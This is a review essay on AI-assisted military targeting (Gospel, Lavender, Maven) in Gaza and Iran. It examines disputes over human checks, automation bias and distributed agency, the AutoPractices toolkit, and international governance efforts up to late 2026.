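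The Israeli military rejects this account. In a June 2024 statement, it called Gospel and Lavender "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and said that human analysts always identify the targets. It said that intelligence researchers receive Gospel's recommendations, and that operational and legal advisers examine them further. It had also accused +972 of exaggerating the tools' role, the online magazine Responsible Statecraft reported.

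The army and the whistleblowers agree that the tools exist and that people approve the targets, but they disagree about what approval involved. The army's statement may accurately describe its rules, while the whistleblowers describe what some units did under pressure. But they cannot both be right about the units that reportedly treated the list as an order. The whistleblowers' account is hard to dismiss because it is more specific and partly incriminates them, but they are anonymous and may have seen only part of the process. The army has records that could settle the disagreement, but it also has a strong interest in the outcome.

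Nadibaidze and colleagues report both versions in their text, but their table gives only the army's, describing the targets from Gospel and Lavender as "double-checked by humans". An accurate entry would have been "Humans approve the targets; extent of checks disputed".

### Doctrine and software in Gaza

Nadibaidze and colleagues attribute the destruction of Gaza to the way people and machines worked together, rather than to software. In their account, this took place under a particular targeting doctrine and particular rules of engagement, the orders that determine when soldiers may use force. They describe a long-standing Israeli policy of deliberately disproportionate force, known as the Dahiya doctrine, though their main source for it is a newspaper opinion article. They also cite reports that the rules changed after 7 October. The army had previously marked only senior commanders as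 human targets, but it began marking any suspected militant and accepting many more civilian deaths in each attack. Days into the war, a military spokesperson said that "right now we're focused on what causes maximum damage".

The 2014 war supports this explanation. A UN inquiry found that in that war, years before the first reports about Gospel, Israeli strikes killed as many as 742 people in their homes. (The review's footnote for this figure mistakenly cites a UN report on Syria.) The new rules also help explain why the army wanted software like Lavender. Analysts could not have checked tens of thousands of suspected militants by the old method within weeks. Lavender made it feasible to target them all, and Where's Daddy made it easier to strike them at home, where their families were.

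However, the paper's claim that the effects did not result from the tools' outputs goes too far. If one name in ten was wrong and nobody checked the names properly, some people died because of a wrong output. An Israeli colonel also said that AI let the army find new targets faster than it attacked them for the first time. Without the software, the army might have run out of targets sooner or chosen them even less carefully, and the available evidence cannot show which.

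*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, judges that the tools served speed more than accuracy. According to the European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025), critics have also complained that the army did not assess its strikes afterwards to improve how it used the tools. The 90% figure from the first weeks may therefore be the only measurement anyone made of Lavender's accuracy.

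The review wrongly presents two figures as estimates of civilian deaths: 41,020 by September 2024, and about 186,000. The lower figure is the Gaza health ministry's count, as relayed by the UN's humanitarian office, and it does not separate civilians from fighters. The higher figure comes from a letter in The Lancet by Khatib, McKee and Yusuf, who took the roughly 37,000 deaths reported by June 2024 and assumed four indirect deaths for each, for instance from disease or lack of medical care. It is a projection of all the deaths the war might cause, including those of fighters. Neither figure shows how many people died in attacks planned with the help of AI.

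In the 2025 interview with Marijan, Nadibaidze said that outsiders cannot always verify the information about Gaza and Ukraine, but that it reveals general trends, including faster decisions and too much trust in decision support systems' output. She called this trust "legally and ethically unsound" and not necessarily useful even in military terms. She also repeated the review's argument that technology is not an outside force acting on people, and said that judgements about appropriate use have to consider the differences between conflicts.

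### Differences between the systems

Wood and colleagues object to debating military "AI" in general, because criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. For example, facial recognition may work worse for some ethnic groups, while software that transcribes intercepted radio traffic may misunderstand a dialect. A system like Lavender also raises the worry that people will let it decide who may be killed. Wood and colleagues cite the 2024 review only as background, without criticising it.

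The objection nonetheless applies to parts of the review. Nadibaidze and colleagues recognise that the risks depend on the system and the task, but they discuss Maven's approval rate and Lavender's 20-second check together as signs that people have too little time. An analyst can see from a drone image whether the yellow box contains a tank. Checking whether a man belongs to Hamas takes far longer than 20 seconds, because a photograph can't show it and the analyst has to go back to the phone records and informants' reports behind the score. Forty-five seconds could therefore be enough for some of Maven's targets, but 20 seconds could hardly ever be enough for Lavender's.

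### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces used Maven in a much larger campaign than the strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to CSIS, it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck without it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000 targets, or a little over 300 a day, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. That daily rate is lower than the one the Israeli army reported for its first five weeks in Gaza, though the two armies may count targets differently.

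Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, said people would remember Iran as the first large operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Sankar was promoting his company's product, and Israeli officers had said much the same about Gaza in 2021. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when reporters asked how well Maven had performed in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that AI was used but said humans made the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

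On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school next to a Revolutionary Guards base in Minab, southern Iran. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Klare cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found the US responsible. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

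If the intelligence was out of date, an officer approving the target could have seen an accurate picture of the building without knowing it was a school. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to check newer sources. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so it is still unclear what Maven displayed at Minab and whether anyone questioned it.

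## Human agency and proposed rules for military AI

The American and Israeli armed forces both answer criticism of their targeting software by saying that people make the final decisions. Nadibaidze and colleagues do not dispute this in their 2024 review, but they argue that it guarantees little, since an officer can have the power to reject a target without the time or knowledge to judge it. They ask instead how much human agency remains, meaning the capacity to understand a situation, decide deliberately and act in a way that makes someone responsible for the result.

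### How a person in the loop loses agency

A person is "in the loop" if a system needs their approval to continue, and "on the loop" if they watch it and can step in. Neither term describes the quality of the decision. An officer given a program's list of suspected gun positions exercises agency only if they know roughly how the program finds guns and when it fails, have time to weigh each entry, and can delay or refuse an attack.

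An officer working through a list of twelve suggested targets is less likely to consider a target that the software missed, or to consider not firing at all. In their 2025 submission to the UN, the AutoNorms researchers warn of anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one receives. They think programs that recommend a course of action make such biases worse, because users then see fewer options.

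Time pressure makes it harder to check what is on the list. The review also cites Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on "cognitive action bias", the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. An officer with ten seconds to decide whether a shape is a gun or a tractor may fire rather than wait for another image.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers have documented it in healthcare, transport and aviation. People may over-trust a system even when they know it makes mistakes, and are more likely to when its output confirms what they already believe. If the officer expects guns in the valley, a wrong entry showing them there will look plausible.

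Armies also link several systems. One program may recognise objects in drone video, a second may combine them with intercepted calls, and a third may rank the results. If two programs each get nine entries in ten right, and the second cannot correct the first program's errors, only about eight in ten of the final entries are right. The officer who sees the final list may not know which step went wrong. Nadibaidze and colleagues consider this a risk even when nobody is in a hurry. They add that the screen's design, including its colours, can affect what people accept.

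An officer with enough time and knowledge may still approve too many targets if commanders want large numbers of them. More targets at the same error rate mean more wrong ones. One Israeli whistleblower described having "zero added-value as a human" when approving Lavender's suggestions. The software, the orders or both may have caused this.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. Automation bias is well established in civilian work, but the review's evidence on targeting comes mostly from what soldiers told journalists. An experiment in which officers checked target lists containing planted errors would give a much better measure of how often they miss mistakes.

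### Distributed agency

Nadibaidze and colleagues describe agency as distributed between the human and the machine, because each influences the other. They conclude that it makes little sense to ask which of the two made a decision. An officer's idea of what looks suspicious depends partly on what the program displays, and the program depends on the examples people labelled and the settings they chose.

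Such sharing is not always bad. AutoNorms places it on a spectrum by how much room for judgement it gives people. For example, an officer can check a program's label when the drone image appears next to it, but has nothing to check when the program shows only a score.

The review criticises a Guardian headline about Lavender, "The machine did it coldly", for treating the software as if it were a person. It cites the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who worries less about robots replacing people than about people starting to decide like robots. *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asked journalists to stop mentioning the Terminator films because they lead people to expect machines that become conscious and hate humanity.

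Even if people and machines share every decision, the authors argue that people must still answer for it, because the law of armed conflict holds only people responsible. But they also ask how a court could fairly blame an officer who had no real chance to judge. Suppose a developer sets the score above which a program marks someone as a fighter. A low threshold finds more fighters but also marks more innocent people. The officer who approves the target may never have seen this setting, let alone agreed with it. The concept of distributed agency helps to find such hidden decisions, but it offers no rule for dividing the blame.

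### Objections to the argument

Some soldiers distrust software while others over-trust it, and both problems can occur in the same army. Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge that people may dismiss a correct output because it differs from what they expected, and that learning about algorithms' errors may reduce trust further. Ignoring a correct warning that a building is a school is as dangerous as accepting a wrong target, so training should teach people when to trust a system rather than make them generally suspicious of it.

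Another objection is that staff have to check every target, whoever or whatever proposed it. John Tramazzo, whom the review quotes, wrote that "staffs and commanders will (and must) always vet and validate targets". They do have that duty, but the whistleblowers' account of Lavender contradicts his prediction that they will always fulfil it. Brad Boyd, who takes a stricter view, accepts software that identifies targets if people can correct its mistakes, but considers it unsafe to let software nominate targets, especially when there is too little time to correct errors.

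Better information can also protect civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross has said that AI may help people make decisions that comply with the law, because it can collect and analyse information faster. The review adds that armies could use such software to warn people in danger or to estimate the damage to a power plant, and that Ukraine uses a Palantir program to plan mine clearance. The benefit depends on what an army wants to do with the information. A program that signals when a man is at home could help soldiers wait until he is away from his family before attacking, although Israeli soldiers reportedly used one such program, Where's Daddy, to attack men while they were at home with their families.

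Defenders of the software also point out that people make biased and mistaken decisions, especially when they have too much information. Nadibaidze and colleagues reply that software learns from data that contain human biases, and that one should judge people and software together. This is a good reply, but by that standard the review's own evidence has a gap, because its figures for Maven compare human analysts with the software and do not show how well analysts did when they used it.

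### The review's recommendations

Nadibaidze and colleagues want people to oversee an AI system from before its design until after its use. Developers and users should test and audit it regularly, including how well people work with it. Operators should compare its output with other sources, and their training should cover human weaknesses as well as technical ones. Armies may also have to change their targeting doctrines. Nadibaidze and colleagues concede that some technical faults may have no solution, including biased data and brittleness, a model's tendency to fail in conditions unlike those in its training.

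They also concede that limiting the speed of targeting in general would be difficult, "or perhaps unrealistic", so they call for limits in particular settings, especially towns and other populated areas. Armies buy this software largely to act faster than their enemies, and few would give up that advantage unless others did too.

They do not propose a figure or explain how such a limit would work. An army could program its software to block approval for the first two minutes, but an officer could wait without checking the target. It would be more useful to require a second, recent source for each target in a populated area, and to have the software record whether the officer opened it. Investigators could check the record after a strike. The army would still have to keep the records and show them to someone outside the chain of command.

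The review leaves open whether the rules should be law. It recommends "legally binding norms and/or a bottom-up standard-setting process", in which people who build and use the systems work out operational standards. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already covers part of the subject. It obliges states that have joined the protocol to review whether new weapons, means or methods of warfare are lawful. The United States and Israel have not joined. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that Article 36 reviews should include decision support, because armies use it to wage war even though it is not a weapon. They add that states have no common way to conduct the reviews, which makes the duty hard to enforce.

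If armies' habits have already lowered the standard for human control, as the AutoNorms project holds, basing new standards on practice and leaving them to practitioners could lower it further. The researchers try to avoid this by choosing good practices deliberately and involving lawyers, academics and campaigners. In their UN submission, they ask states to identify problematic practices as well as good ones, and to discuss decision support with people outside government.

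### The AutoPractices consultation

Nadibaidze and Bode consulted 47 people from every continent except Antarctica for the *Map of Practices*. The team collected survey answers and interviews between October 2024 and March 2025, sorted them by theme and discussed a draft at two workshops. The survey had eight open questions, most of which asked for up to three concerns, activities or training measures.

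The answers produced eight themes. Three were that AI should not replace human decisions, that people must be able to intervene, and that users should keep giving developers feedback. The other five were training, political judgement, testing, accountability and risk assessment. Agreement on such broad points is unsurprising, because the questionnaire defined human agency and asked how to ensure it. The team had also listed nine themes it expected to find, and most of them reappeared.

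Some of the individual suggestions are more informative:

- Contracts could entitle an army to free changes, as one respondent proposed, if conditions drift away from those the software learned from and its users lose control. Otherwise the army may depend on a supplier whose product no longer works as designed.
- Armies could limit how long they use a system before testing it again.
- Commanders could slow down through "tactical patience", with an exception for defence against fast-moving threats such as incoming missiles.
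- Designers could build in ways for operators to question an output, slow the system down or switch it off.

The AutoPractices project turned the map into a toolkit in January 2026, by which time 49 people had taken part. The toolkit groups the practices by nine stages in a system's life, from decisions made before development to reuse or retirement. Most of the contributors' answers concerned the early stages. Senior commanders may have less choice than they think, because developers and buyers have already decided what the system looks for and displays. The toolkit recommends more human intervention where the risk is higher, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and tests that do not rely on the seller's claims. It also warns that documents alone do not reduce risk if people are afraid to report mistakes.

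The toolkit assumes that people exercise their agency humanely, without intending to do harm or break the law. This is a large assumption, since the Russian operators who hunted civilians with drones also had agency by the project's definition. Protecting civilians from deliberate attacks or permissive orders requires rules about what people may do, and someone to enforce them.

Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues argue in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* that governments must now put their general principles into practical terms. The toolkit does this in part, but it lets each army choose its own risk thresholds and methods, so two armies could follow it and still give their officers very different amounts of time and information.

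### Three great powers and the case for a treaty

In a 2023 article, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues examine why the UN talks on autonomous weapons had stalled. They compare the weapons programmes of China, Russia and the United States, three of the largest developers of such weapons, and the three countries' conduct in the talks.

China, Russia and the United States were all sceptical of global rules on autonomous weapons. China said it supported a ban, but defined the weapons so narrowly that it would remain free to develop many others. Russia opposed any binding instrument. The United States stressed that autonomy could benefit civilians. The authors conclude that these states' development of autonomous weapons had made the talks less likely to produce rules, and they expect little change because of the war in Ukraine and the rivalry between the powers.

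They also argue that designers in effect set rules when they build a weapon. An autonomous weapon searches for objects that match a target profile, such as a certain weight, sound or radar signature. A broad profile misses fewer enemy vehicles but also matches more civilian ones. A profile based on the weight of an armoured carrier might also match a loaded lorry. Whoever sets the profile decides how much risk to impose on lorry drivers, usually without any public debate.

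The article calls for a state or group of states to start negotiations outside the CCW and its consensus rule, and argues that a treaty would be valuable even without the three powers. The comparison cannot show how much the three weapons programmes contributed to the deadlock, because the consensus rule could have caused it anyway. A treaty without the main developers might put some pressure on the states whose practices worry the authors most, but it would not bind them.

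### Governance in December 2026

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a May 2026 briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) wrote that regulation had some momentum, with states from several regions calling for negotiations, but that individual great powers could still block them. The outcome of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November confirmed both points, as states agreed to work on an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

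Decision support has received attention more recently. In September 2024, world leaders agreed in the UN's Pact for the Future to "advance with urgency" the talks on autonomous weapons, as Nadibaidze (2024) noted in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* on the law blog Opinio Juris. That December, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI more broadly, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life of an AI system and encourages states to address the opportunities and risks.

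The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarised the views that governments submitted. In 2026 the UN held informal exchanges on the subject, where Bode presented the toolkit's advice on feedback and record-keeping. These steps have brought decision support into UN discussions, but the exchanges are not treaty negotiations.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began outside the UN and include companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. The first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, produced a Call to Action and a Blueprint for Action, neither binding. GC REAIM, a commission that the Dutch government launched at the first summit, published a guidance report, *Responsible by Design*, in 2025. Nadibaidze and colleagues praised the summits' open format as a way to balance security and humanitarian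 concerns. The AutoPractices team was more critical of the principles such initiatives have produced, finding them broad and often ambiguous.

In a June 2025 report, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommended that states consider a separate multilateral process for decision support and apply lessons from the talks on autonomous weapons. Alexander Blanchard, who co-wrote the report, also belongs to the AutoPractices team, so the recommendation is not an independent endorsement of the team's approach. A separate process could deal with intelligence data, screen design and the checking of target lists, but it would need the support of governments that have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty.
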